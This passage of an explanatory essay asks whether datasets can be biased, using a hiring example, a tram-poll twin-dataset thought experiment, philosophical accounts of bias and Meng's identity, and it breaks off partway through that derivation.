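# Can Data Be Biased? Sampling Bias, Label Bias and Historical Bias in Datasets

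## How datasets are made and what "bias" means

A dataset is a collection of records, each describing one case, such as a patient, a photograph or a job applicant. Machine-learning models are programs that find patterns in old cases and apply them to new ones. When a model works badly for some group of people, its builders often blame "biased data", which can mean at least three things. The dataset may cover the wrong people (sampling bias). The answers in it may be wrong more often for some groups than for others (label bias). Or the records may accurately describe an unjust world (historical bias). Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether any of these is a fault in the data. The distinction matters in practice because fixing one kind of bias can leave another in place.

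*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One is building a smile detector and notices that it misses smiles more often on women's faces. She collects images of women until both sexes appear in equal numbers, and the detector gets better at women. Her co-worker wants to predict which job candidates are suitable, using a dataset in which a person has rated each candidate. His model rarely picks women, so he also collects many more records of women, but the results don't change. Adding data fixed the smile detector's shortage of images of women, but the hiring model was trained on human ratings that were a poor guide to women's actual qualifications, and every new record came with another rating of the same kind.

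The story is a toy example, so it doesn't show how common either problem is. The paper's 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, replaces the smile detector with a model that misses heart attacks in women and leaves the hiring half unchanged.

### From the world to a dataset

Numbers make the hiring engineer's trouble easier to see. Suppose a company expects 1,000 applicants next year, 500 women and 500 men, and suppose that half of each group would do the job well. The company holds records of 200 past applicants, 160 men and 40 women. A recruiter marked each of them "suitable" or "unsuitable". Four of the records might look like this, with a last column that nobody at the company can see:

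| Applicant | Gender | Years of experience | Skills test | Recruiter's mark | Would do the job well (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | man | 6 | 81 | suitable | yes |
| B | woman | 6 | 81 | unsuitable | yes |
| C | man | 2 | 55 | suitable | no |
| D | woman | 3 | 58 | unsuitable | no |

The 1,000 future applicants are the *target population*, meaning everyone the company wants its model to cover. The 200 past applicants are the *sample*. Gender, experience and test score are *features*, the recorded facts that a model can use. The recruiter's mark is the *label*, the recorded value that the model learns to predict. The company really wants to know each applicant's ability to do the job, but no column records it. Social scientists call such a quantity a *construct*, and a measurable stand-in for it a *proxy*. The recruiter's mark is a proxy for job ability. Features can be proxies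 too, as when years of experience stand in for skill.

Suresh and Guttag write the making of a dataset as a chain of functions. Let X and Y be the ideal features and labels, the ones a builder would record if she could. Then:

- a sampling function s takes the N members of the target population and picks the n cases that enter the dataset;
- a function r turns the ideal features X into the recorded features X′;
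- a function t turns the ideal labels Y into the recorded labels Y′.

The builder wants to learn the function from X to Y, but the model can only learn the one from X′ to Y′. Afterwards, the function k evaluates the model on test data, and the function h turns the model's output into a decision, often through a person, such as a manager who reads the output and decides whom to interview.

In the hiring data, s produced four men for every woman, although half of next year's applicants will be women. The recruiter's marking is t. Suppose the recruiter marked half of the men suitable (80 of 160) but only 30% of the women (12 of 40). The engineer then adds 120 more women, marked by the same recruiter at the same rate. Now 48 of the 160 women are marked suitable, which is still 30%. The engineer has fixed s but left t unchanged. If anything, a model trained to reproduce the marks now has more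 evidence for ranking women lower, because the dataset has four times as many examples of the recruiter doing so. Suresh and Guttag point out that anyone who fixes a problem by changing s implicitly assumes that r and t are acceptable.

### Four meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" was originally neutral. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it to the Old French *biais*, meaning a slant, and to the game of bowls, where players used it for the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. They tentatively credit the statistician Ronald Fisher with introducing it to statistics as a term for deviation from a true value.

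**An estimator's expected error.** An *estimand* is the quantity someone wants to learn from data, and an *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample into an estimate of it. The estimator's bias is E[estimate] − true value, where E[ ] is the average over all the samples the procedure could have produced. A single sample that gives a poor estimate by chance is therefore not evidence of bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from NIST, the US standards institute, also distinguishes systematic distortion from random error, which cancels out on average.

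Suppose the estimand is the share of next year's applicants who would do the job well, with a true value of 0.50, and the estimator is the share of records marked "suitable". If the records contain four men for every woman, and the recruiter passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the estimator averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, a bias of −0.04. After the engineer balances the sexes, it averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40, a bias of −0.10. Balancing the sample makes the estimate worse because the shortage of women had hidden part of the recruiter's error. If the marks had matched ability, the unbalanced sample would not have biased this estimate, since half of each group would do the job well.

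**Inductive bias.** Any finite dataset is compatible with infinitely many patterns, most of which fit the existing records without predicting new ones. A learning algorithm has to prefer some patterns over others before it can predict anything new. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in a 1980 paper that argued learning algorithms need it (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020, *Bias in Machine Learning*). For example, if the hiring data include no applicant with a test score of 70, a model can predict such an applicant's suitability only by making an assumption, such as that suitability rises with the score. A model whose assumptions are too weak can fit noise in the records, while one whose assumptions are too strong misses real patterns.

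So a learner needs this bias, and whether it creates bias in the statistician's sense depends on whether the assumption is true. *How to Shift Bias* calculates the statistical bias of a learner that guesses yes or no. Let w be the strength of its assumption, from 0 to 1, and p the small chance that it guesses wrongly when it relies on the data alone. The size of the statistical bias is (1 − w)p if the assumption is correct and (1 − w)p + w if it is wrong. A learner that trusts its assumption completely therefore has a statistical bias of 0 if the assumption is correct and 1, the maximum, if it is wrong.

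Gu and Oelke (2019), in *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning*, call data biased when the distribution of the sample differs from that of the population. They illustrate this with an artificial hiring dataset. An IT department invites anyone who scores above 0.7 in two of four skills, one of which is PyTorch, a programming tool. The records date from when PyTorch was new, and no applicant in them scored above 0.7 in it. A model trained on those records rejects most of today's applicants who are strong in Python and PyTorch, although the department's rule would invite them. The bias comes from an outdated sample rather than from prejudice.

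Gu and Oelke also use the term "sample selection bias" for a very different case. If recruiters used to discriminate against applicants of some race, they say, race will correlate with the label. In terms of the chain, the name looks like a mistake, or at least unhelpful, because the fault lies in the recruiters' decisions. Sampling more of those decisions, however carefully, would reproduce it.

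**Unfair treatment.** In everyday speech, a biased judge or employer treats people unfairly, and most people have this meaning in mind when they worry about AI. Skew can occur without unfair treatment, as two cases from the philosopher Catherine Stinson show. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes school boards in the Toronto area that assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order during the pandemic. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, lost two weeks of school. Stinson once supervised a university exam in a hall that held the last alphabetical group, about 80 students, all but one of them Asian. The sorting was just as lopsided, but nobody was disadvantaged because the hall had the same desks and light as the others.

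A difference in treatment is not enough to count as bias in this fourth sense either. A bank's loan model exists to treat applicants differently, as Hellström and colleagues point out. Few people object when it rejects someone with a very low income, but they do object when it rejects someone for their ethnicity. The reason is legal and moral, and the arithmetic alone can't distinguish the two cases. International standards bodies nevertheless leave out the moral part and define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" (quoted in Smith 2023, *Operationalising AI bias standards*). Under that definition, the bank's income rule is biased, as is any working classifier.

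The standard account of the moral kind comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. They reserve the word "bias" for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly, and divide it by source. *Preexisting* bias exists before the system does, in society or in the people who design the system. *Technical* bias comes from how the system is built, for example with a screen too small to show every option, a faulty random-number generator, or a crude formal version of a complicated idea. *Emergent* bias appears once people use the system, for instance when a designer supplies written instructions to users who cannot read.

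The division is hard to apply to data. Stinson tests it on Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes as people drove and reported them to the city for repair. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they would have got more of the repairs. All three labels fit, because the inequality already existed, the design depended on a certain kind of phone, and the users weren't the ones the designers had imagined. The case is much clearer in Suresh and Guttag's notation, where s selected roads that smartphone owners drive on. This leaves open who was to blame, but an engineer can use it to see where to look for the problem.

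### Why "biased data" is a poor diagnosis

Researchers who write about bias often don't say which meaning they intend. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from four leading groups of AI conferences over ten years, all on bias that concerns human identity or opinion, and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition. Many of those papers gave a formula for measuring bias but didn't explain what it was supposed to capture. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 AI articles that mention bias into 18 topics, in some of which "bias" is just a parameter to tune. The narrower review is better evidence that researchers use the term vaguely, because a search for the word also brings in papers on unrelated subjects, such as "bias fields" in brain scans.

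Lists of types have not cleared up the confusion over the word "bias". In *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) list representation bias, population bias and sampling bias separately, though all three concern a mismatch between the people in the data and the people outside it. The technical report that Smith presents defines 23 types, while NIST uses three: systemic, statistical and human. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the word's grammar, because "bias" always implies a "relative to" that speakers leave out.

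Suresh and Guttag object, on more practical grounds, that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to help anyone decide what to do next, and that it implies a dataset is a fixed object, separate from the process that made it. They instead listed six sources of harm, only some of which concern the dataset, and added a seventh, learning bias, in 2021.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Nearest of the three kinds |
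|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world as it is leads to a harmful model, even with perfect sampling and measurement | Historical bias |
| Representation bias | Too few cases from some part of the population | Sampling bias, in part |
| Measurement bias | Features or labels are poor proxies, or work differently across groups | Label bias, where the fault is in the label |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | None; a fault in the model |
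| Learning bias | Choices in training widen gaps in performance | None; a fault in the model |
| Evaluation bias | Test data or measures of success do not suit the people the model will serve | Sometimes sampling bias, in the test data |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its purpose | None; a fault in the use |

The terms do not match exactly. Representation bias, for example, is broader than sampling bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset drawn from adults aged 18 to 40, about 5% of whom are pregnant. A perfect random sample will also be about 5% pregnant, so it has no sampling bias, but a model trained on it may still do badly on pregnant patients because the sample includes so few of them. The term "learning bias" can also mislead, because Hellström and colleagues list it as a synonym for inductive bias, which every learner needs.

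Suresh and Guttag also changed their minds about where historical bias sits. In 2019 they placed it in r and t, next to measurement bias, which contradicts their statement that it can arise when measurement is perfect. In the revision they moved it to the distribution of X and Y in the whole population, which changed their advice. They had expected any adjustment of s to be ineffective against historical bias. In the later version they still expect little from simply collecting more data, but allow that a builder might deliberately over-sample or under-sample some cases so that the dataset no longer mirrors the world she objects to.

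Whether the hiring engineer's ratings are accurate depends on the construct they are meant to measure. Suresh and Guttag treat human ratings of candidates as a source of measurement bias. Hellström and colleagues call prejudice in labels "annotator bias" if annotators assigned the labels to build the dataset, but historical bias if the labels are decisions people made at the time, such as old loan approvals. The data could be identical in both cases. Applicant B's "unsuitable" label correctly records the recruiter's decision but is wrong about whether she could do the job.

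## Arguments that data cannot be biased, and the replies

People who object to the phrase "biased data" tend to give one of three arguments. The category argument is that bias belongs to people and procedures, and a dataset is neither. The accuracy argument is that a dataset has nothing wrong with it if all its records are true. The relativity argument is that whether a dataset counts as biased depends on the question someone asks, so bias cannot be a property of the data. Each argument contains some truth, and a good way to find out how much is to compare two datasets that differ only in how they were produced.

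### Twin datasets

Suppose 40% of the adults in a large town want a new tram line. A researcher draws ten names by lottery from a complete list of residents, and all ten answer. A second researcher posts a form online and keeps the first ten replies. Supporters of the tram are three times as likely as other people to fill in the form, so on average two-thirds of its replies come from supporters: 0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.67. Samples of volunteers often have this problem because people with strong opinions are more likely to come forward than people who don't care, according to a University of Texas guide to statistics.

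Suppose both researchers happen to reach the same ten people and record the same answers, so their files are identical. The table shows how likely each method is to produce each of two possible results.

| Supporters among the ten | Chance by lottery | Chance by online form | Distance from the town's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 0 points |
| 7 | 4% | 26% | 30 points |

Each row describes a possible pair of twins. Are both files biased, or one, or neither?

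The answer depends on the difference between an unrepresentative sample and a biased procedure. A sample is *unrepresentative* when it differs from the target population in some respect that matters for the estimand. That depends only on the records and the town, so twin files are either both representative on this question, as when each has four supporters, or both unrepresentative, as when each has seven. A procedure is *biased*, in the statistician's sense, when its average error is not zero. The lottery's average error is zero and the online form's is 27 points, whichever ten people are in a given sample.

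A sample of 1,000 people chosen by lottery would usually give a result within about 3 points of the true figure, while an online form with 1,000 replies would stay near 67%. So a researcher who finds seven supporters out of ten needs to know whether those ten were chosen by lottery or replied to an online form before she decides whether more of the same data would help.

Current usage is split between the two ideas. HRDAG's *Yes, Your Dataset is Probably Biased* (2026), by the human-rights statistician Megan Price, defines bias as "systematic differences between the population and the sample we observe". The word "systematic" excludes the lottery's seven supporters, who were drawn by chance. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) instead measures bias as a distance between the distribution in the data and the expected one. One such measure, total variation distance, is 0.3 for both files with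 seven supporters and 0 for both files with four, so it cannot distinguish between files with the same number of supporters. It would also be above zero for three in four lotteries of this size, since only a quarter draw exactly four supporters.

Shaw, Fernández Pinto and Wilholt (2026), in *Biases in Scientific Inquiry*, find that researchers identify biases by several criteria, including mechanism and effect. Only the online file is biased if judged by mechanism, but both files with seven supporters are if judged by effect. Mechanism seems the more useful test here, because "unrepresentative" already describes the effect.

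### The category argument

Someone who thinks that neither twin is biased can argue from three premises:

1. To be biased is to have a tendency to err in one direction or to favour one side.
2. Only something that acts or operates repeatedly, such as a person, an instrument or a sampling procedure, has tendencies.
3. A finished dataset is a fixed set of records, which does nothing.

It follows that a dataset cannot be biased, although the people and procedures behind it can.

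Statistical theory gives this argument some support, since an expected error belongs to a procedure and not to a single file. EEHH Stanford's *Meng's Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll* sets out a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that makes the separation visible. For a population of N people, the sample mean is

Σ RⱼGⱼ / Σ Rⱼ,

where Gⱼ is person j's answer (here 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else), and Rⱼ is 1 if that person entered the dataset and 0 if not. The twins have the same Gs and the same Rs. They differ only in what set the Rs, which was a lottery in one case and the residents' own enthusiasm in the other.

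Premise 2 is too strict. A weighted ball from the game of bowls is biased even while it sits on a shelf, because of how it would roll. Similarly, the seven-supporter file does nothing while it sits on a disk, but every analyst who uses it to estimate the town's support in the obvious way will get 70%.

The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that any property of a dataset must show up in its records. Many things have properties that depend on their history. Two banknotes can be physically identical even though one is a forgery, because the mint did not make it. Similarly, only one of the two identical datasets was collected from volunteers, though examining the files would not reveal which.

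A defender could reply that this makes the bias of data second-hand. On this view, only the procedure is really biased, and people extend the word to its product, much as they call a diet "healthy" because it keeps people healthy. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly denies that any one kind of biased thing is more fundamental than the rest. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists coins, weather forecasting methods, descriptions, laws, judges and beliefs among the kinds he recognizes. People aren't more fundamental either, since a person may count as biased because of a biased belief. If second-hand bias weren't real bias, many people we consider biased wouldn't be biased either.

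Kelly also separates the bias of a process from the bias of its outcome. A review in Public Discourse gives the example of a presidential pollster who interviews 1,000 people in one small Californian city whose residents happen to be perfectly representative of the United States. The process is biased, but the outcome isn't. The online form that yields four supporters out of ten is a smaller example of the same thing. An unbiased process can also produce a biased outcome. The reviewer imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his philosophical work and getting one that greatly exaggerates his influence.

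The category argument therefore shows that anyone who calls a dataset biased in the statistician's sense is making a claim about a procedure and should be able to say which procedure, but it doesn't show that the phrase "biased dataset" is nonsense.

### The accuracy argument

A company accused of using biased data may answer that it has checked every record and found no mistakes. Spelled out, the defence is that:

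1. data can mislead people only by containing falsehoods;
2. every record in this dataset is true;
3. a collection of true records contains no falsehoods;
4. so this dataset cannot mislead anyone, and is not biased.

The first premise is the problem. All ten records in the seven-supporter file are correct, but anyone who uses them to estimate support in the town will still be off by 30 points. The mix of people in the file is misleading, and no single record contains that mix. Kelly discusses the same possibility in storytelling, where a writer can select only true facts and still leave readers with a false impression.

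One objection is that the false statement "70% of the town wants the tram" is the reader's inference and appears nowhere in the file. That would be fair if users received only columns of numbers. But Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, point out that researchers interpret data more specifically by drawing on conventions, accompanying notes and knowledge of how the data were produced. For example, the file name "Residents' views on the tram" encourages readers to draw a conclusion about residents from the ten answers inside, whereas "First ten replies to our online form" would do so much less, if at all.

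Their main illustration also casts doubt on the second premise. A weather station logs "35" for the millimetres of water in its rain gauge. The entry may be accurate about the water in the gauge but too low as a record of rainfall, because wind affects how much the gauge catches. A meteorologist who knows the wind speed can correct the figure, and one who already knows the true rainfall can use the same entry to estimate the wind. Nobody can say whether "35" is true without knowing what it is supposed to record, which was also the difficulty with applicant B's "unsuitable" label.

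A narrower version of the accuracy argument works. If a dataset includes every member of the target population and correctly records what the user wants to know about each one, a simple count has no sampling or labelling error. Such datasets are rare, but HRDAG believes it has one covering every person killed in the Kosovo conflict of the late 1990s. Critics could still call such a dataset historically biased.

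### The relativity argument

The remaining argument starts from an observation that practitioners often make themselves, that whether a dataset is biased depends on the task. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) describes a set of photographs in which every cat is indoors next to a food bowl and every dog is outside on green ground. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, the bowls are a serious bias, since a program could learn to recognise bowls instead of cats. If the same photographs are used to detect animals that are eating, the bowls are not a bias, and the dog photographs are the ones that do not fit.

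Whether data are biased depends on the choice of population as much as the choice of task. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023) considers a firm that can learn about an outcome only from consumers who agree to share their data. It calls the sample biased when those consumers' characteristics differ from the target population's, but the target can be the customers the firm wants rather than the general public. Some skews are also harmless, since having too many young people in a sample won't distort an estimate of an outcome that doesn't vary with age.

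From cases like these, a sceptic can reason as follows:

1. Whether a dataset is biased can change while the dataset stays exactly the same.
2. If a property really belongs to a thing, the thing cannot gain or lose it without changing.
3. So bias is not a property of datasets, and the word only reports what somebody wants from them.

The second premise is false of many everyday properties. The same key can fit one lock and not another, yet a locksmith can make it fit by filing the key. "Too small", "poisonous" and "waterproof enough" also relate a thing to something else, and whether they apply is a matter of fact once someone specifies what that is.

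Kelly treats relativity as an ordinary feature of bias in people too. In one of his examples, Frieda is certain before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Her certainty is the same in both cases, so whether she is biased depends on her role and isn't a matter of taste.

So the first premise of the relativity argument is right, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Calling data biased is a judgment about the data together with a use. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mismatch between the two counts as "bias" rather than just "error".

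### What turns an error into a bias

Kelly's answer is the *norm-theoretic* account, on which a bias, in the sense that people object to, is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. For example, a court ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Random mistakes don't make it biased, but mistakes that keep falling on defendants of one race do. In a milder sense, which implies no criticism, a bent coin is biased because it departs from the standard set by a fair coin.

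Datasets fit this account fairly well. If a sample should match the town, the online form departs from that standard systematically. The lottery's seven supporters are harder to classify because that departure was random, though only at the moment of the draw. A mint with excellent machines may bend one coin by accident, and that coin will then favour one side for as long as people toss it. Likewise, a file that is unrepresentative by chance will produce the same error each time someone uses it. This is one way to make sense of a biased outcome from an unbiased process, and it explains why people are tempted to call both twins biased.

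The account also helps explain why arguments about datasets go on so long. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a dataset is biased, because they judge it by different standards.

The weakness of defining bias as a systematic departure from a standard is that many such departures don't look like biases. Kelly himself gives the examples of people who always mispronounce certain words or always make the same mistake in long division. The Notre Dame review adds people who habitually commit a logical fallacy, such as concluding that it rained because the street is wet and rain would have made it wet. Another example in the review is a basketball referee who wrongly calls the foul on the attacker whenever a defender moves into the attacker's path. He does this equally often to both teams. The reviewer considers him incompetent but not biased, though he departs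 from the rules systematically.

Kelly responds that he is not trying to capture every use of the word "bias". He offers an *explication*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy concept with a tidier one that may depart slightly from ordinary usage. The reviewer replies that counting every habitual fallacy as a bias is more than a slight departure.

That complaint seems right about everyday English, but it is weaker when applied to data, because statisticians already use the word in the way the reviewer finds odd. In their sense, bathroom scales that add two kilograms to everybody's weight are biased, even though the error is the same for everyone. The example of the referee is also less clear-cut than it looks. He treats the two teams alike, but he always rules against the attacker, so someone comparing attackers with defenders would have good reason to call him biased.

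The review's other counterexample concerns misleading evidence. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth were wrong, but the reviewer sees no bias in how they fitted their beliefs to the evidence they had. Similarly, someone who reasons carefully from the lottery's seven supporters may conclude that most of the town probably wants the tram, without any bias in her reasoning or in the draw. This is another reason to distinguish "misleading" from "biased".

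Some of Kelly's critics doubt that "bias" has a milder, non-pejorative sense. Berker (2025), who is suspicious of the idea, argues in *Comments on Kelly* that the distinction between the two senses does neither of the things Kelly uses it for, one of which is protecting his account from counterexamples. Antony (2022) takes nearly the opposite position, that a bias is fundamentally a bent or tendency, a definition that does not imply bias is wrong. Kelly replies to his critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), where he rejects the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

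Most talk of biased data could withstand Berker's objection. Price writes that in statistics the word "bias" merely describes a type of data and doesn't suggest malice, but she also wants statisticians to correct for it. A statistician who calls a sample biased is criticising it as a guide to the population, without accusing anyone of prejudice. Berker's view is a bigger challenge to fully neutral uses of the word, such as the inductive bias that every learning algorithm needs.

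*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) starts from that neutral use and defends a *functional* account, which extends the idea of inductive bias from learning algorithms to reasoners of every kind. On this account, biases are the assumptions that settle what the evidence leaves open. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which is why a flat picture of a shaded circle can look like a bump. Social bias has the same structure. Johnson imagines three evaluators who each reject Mary's application to study mathematics: a man who believes women are worse at logic, a woman with egalitarian principles to whom Mary just seems unsuitable, and a program trained on past admissions. Each moves from classifying Mary as a woman to classifying her as unsuitable, though by a different process.

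Johnson's slogan is that "bias exists anywhere induction does". A strict reading of the functional account therefore revives the category argument, because a dataset performs no induction and is only the evidence to which a reasoner adds bias. But Johnson also writes that algorithmic bias, as people standardly use the term, occurs when programs "manifest biases found in the data themselves", and her examples include unrepresentative samples and inaccurate labels.

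Johnson may simply be reporting how people talk, but her account leaves room for a derived sense of "biased data". Someone who uses the ten online replies to judge the town must assume that people who ignored the form think like those who filled it in. That assumption is a bias in Johnson's sense, and here it is false. On this reading, calling the file biased means that it misleads people who rely on the obvious assumption. Johnson also holds that a bias depends partly on a reasoner's surroundings. She describes an evaluator who looks only at test scores and never learns an applicant's gender. She argues that his method could still be a form of gender bias if women score lower because of unequal access to test preparation. If an evaluator's bias can depend on facts outside his head, it would be strange to insist that a file's bias can depend only on its contents.

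Kelly's main objection to the functional account is that many clear cases of bias don't involve inconclusive evidence. For example, a recruiter who has conclusive proof that a woman is the best candidate and rejects her anyway is plainly biased, even though he has no uncertainty to resolve.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, build on a different part of Kelly's book, where he observes that typical biases involve a failure to treat like cases alike. They define bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard" and apply this definition directly to data. A dataset can be lopsided in how it was collected, in how much of each kind of data it holds, or in its content. When the twin files each have seven supporters, both hold too many compared with the town, but only the online file was also collected in a lopsided way. Whether both files are biased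 or only one therefore depends on which kind of bias is meant.

For Waters and Honenberger, none of these asymmetries is bad in itself. They become unacceptable when they make a representation less accurate, lead to an unfair distribution, or break a rule of good reasoning. A dataset about an unequal world generally ought to be unequal, and a perfectly symmetrical one would probably contain little information. But this definition of bias is very broad, because almost any dataset is asymmetrical in some respect. Whether a dataset counts as biased therefore depends mostly on which asymmetries are "contextually relevant", and that again depends on what the dataset is for.

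### Biased for what?

The replies to the three arguments suggest a *relational* view of biased data. On this view, "the dataset is biased" is incomplete, like "the key fits", until it specifies a target population, a quantity that someone wants to know, and a way of estimating that quantity from the data. The table applies the statistician's formula for bias to the online form, assuming that 10% of adults are left-handed and that handedness is unrelated to opinions on trams or to answering forms.

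| Target population | Quantity | True value | Form's average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults in the town | Share who want the tram | 40% | 67% | +27 points |
| People who fill in such forms | Share who want the tram | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| All adults in the town | Share who are left-handed | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The procedure is the same in every row. Only the user's purpose changes, and for each purpose the answer is a matter of arithmetic.

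Some philosophers of science think that whether something is data at all depends on how it is used. Leonelli (2019), in *What distinguishes data from models?*, criticises what she calls the representational view, on which data carry fixed information about the world regardless of who uses them or why. On that view, people can misread data without changing their content. Leonelli argues that something is data because of its role in an inquiry, not because of any property built into it. Her main case is plant growth research that relies on large sets of images, where scientists change what they count as "raw data" to suit different investigations. *An Exploratory Philosophy of Statistical Data* (2020) summarises hers as a relational view, on which something counts as data if people can pass it around and might use it as evidence.

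The relational view of bias doesn't depend on Leonelli's stronger claim about what data are. Someone who thinks that the ten answers have a fixed meaning can still accept that they match one population better than another. But her account does weaken the relativity argument's assumption that a dataset has all its important properties before anyone uses it. Bokulich and Parker agree with her that data have no fixed evidential value, and they propose judging data by their adequacy for a particular purpose. They add that the causes that produced the data limit what the data can show, so nobody could use rain gauge readings to estimate the mass of a distant asteroid.

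An obvious objection to the relational view is that it makes the word "biased" empty, since every dataset fails to match some population and so is biased for something. *On Bias*, from the Dutch research project Combatting Bias, warns that the term could become both "omnipresent" and meaningless, and asks what "true" path people have in mind when they call something biased. It responds by giving up on a single definition and using the word to prompt questions about gaps, power and missing perspectives in a dataset. Those questions may be a good way to start an investigation, but they can't settle whether a particular estimate is too high.

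The objection that calling a dataset biased is trivial, because every dataset is biased for something, partly confuses bias with irrelevance. Data are biased only when they bear on a question and point away from the answer. The online form isn't biased about the mass of an asteroid, because it has no bearing on it. More importantly, even if every dataset is biased for some purpose, the claim that a dataset is biased for a particular purpose isn't trivial, because it can be false. HRDAG's team once mapped the rooms and stacks of the National Police Archives in Guatemala, which hold millions of pages, and used the map to draw a random sample of documents. Calling that sample biased as a guide to the archive's contents would be a substantial accusation, and probably a mistaken one. The claim that it is biased as a guide to everything the police did would be much easier to defend, since officers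 don't write everything down.

The worry does count against people who call a dataset "biased" or "unbiased" without saying more. Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who alleges bias should say which standard the system violates and whether the violation is undesirable. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* specifies a standard by defining a biased sample by comparison with a stated target. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) takes a similar approach to the ethics of datasets. It finds that many problems come from the relation between a dataset's purpose and its other properties, as when people use a collection of faces for facial recognition although it wasn't designed for that. It makes one important exception for purposes that are objectionable in themselves, such as telling from photographs who is gay. A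 dataset that suited such a purpose perfectly would be no better for it.

An analyst can also use a completed charge of bias to decide what to do next. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) add a correction to their statistical model for online samples in which a person's chance of being included depends on the opinion being measured. A cruder correction works for the tram. If the second researcher knows that supporters are three times as likely to reply, she can count each supporter as a third of a person. Her seven supporters then count as 2.33 against three other residents, and her estimate falls from 70% to 44%, close to the true 40%. The first researcher has the same file but no reason to make that correction, so her best estimate is still 70%, with a very wide margin of error.

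## Sampling bias: who gets into the data

The researcher with the online form could correct her tram estimate because she knew that supporters were three times as likely to reply. People who work with a dataset seldom know how much more likely one group was to be included than another, and they can't work it out from the records, because the records omit the people they would need to count.

*Sampling bias* is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the target population. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, it arises from *s*, the function that selects the cases.

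### How people go missing

Researchers usually draw a sample from a list, which survey statisticians call a *sampling frame*. Anyone who isn't on the list can't be sampled, a problem called *incomplete coverage*. During the pandemic, for example, Facebook invited its users to take a survey about COVID-19. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the United States 87% of adults were active on Facebook in 2021, but in India only 40% were, and 76% of those users were men.

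*Non-response* is when people selected for a survey don't answer. It doesn't bias the results if they would have given the same answers, on average, as the people who responded. Yang and colleagues describe CVoter, an Indian telephone poll that used a probability sample, in which each person has a known chance of selection. About 55% of those selected took part. The pollsters then weighted the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matched the census on age, gender, education and rural residence. The poll still overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 14 percentage points on average, probably because people who answered differed from people who didn't in ways the weights didn't account for.

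With *self-selection*, people volunteer to take part, as they did with the tram form. This can be hard to distinguish from non-response. Facebook invited users at random, but so few accepted that the respondents were largely self-selected, and people who worried about the virus may have been keener to answer.

*Survivorship bias* occurs when a dataset leaves out cases that no longer exist. Suppose 100 investment funds opened ten years ago. The 60 that still exist grew by 8% a year on average, while the 40 that closed lost 5% a year. A database of existing funds gives an average of 8%, but the average for all 100 was 2.8%. A bank's records have a similar gap when they include repayment data only for the applicants it accepted.

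Finally, the population can change after someone has sampled it. Data that represented Boston 30 years ago probably won't match the city now. A dispute of this kind broke out in the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit and cited death rates from the 1870 census and other records. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount how activists answered that the Civil War had broken the link between past death rates and future ones. The insurers' figures could have been accurate for 1870 and still have been a poor sample of the people they were about to insure. (The activists also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures were, which is a different objection.)

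### Meng's identity

Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) gives an exact formula for the error in an estimated average when people are missing from the dataset. The derivation takes only a few lines. As before, G is a person's answer, and R is 1 if the person entered the dataset and 0 if not. Let E[ ] be the average over the whole population, and let f be the share of the population in the dataset, so that E[R] = f.

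1. The sample mean is E[RG] / E[R], because R wipes out the answers of everyone who is missing.
2. The true mean is E[G], so the error is E[RG] / E[R] − E[G], which equals (E[RG] − E[R]E[G]) / f.
3. The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so it equals ρ × σ_R × σ_G.
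4. R can only be 0 or 1, so its standard deviation σ_R is √(f(1 − f)).
5. Dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ_G.

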